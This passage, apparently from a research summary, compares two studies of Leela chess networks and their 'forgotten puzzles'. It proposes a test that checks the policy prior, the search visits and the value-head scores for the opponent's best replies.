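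The networks also differ. Fluri and colleagues tested a mostly convolutional network, while Sandmann and colleagues ran all their causal experiments on one transformer. Sandmann's group found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but didn't repeat the steering or search experiments there. A direct test of the explanation would take the recommended moves that failed the check and record the prior of the opponent's best reply, its visits in the first search and the value head's score after it. A low prior, few visits and a score that changes sharply after the reply would support the explanation.
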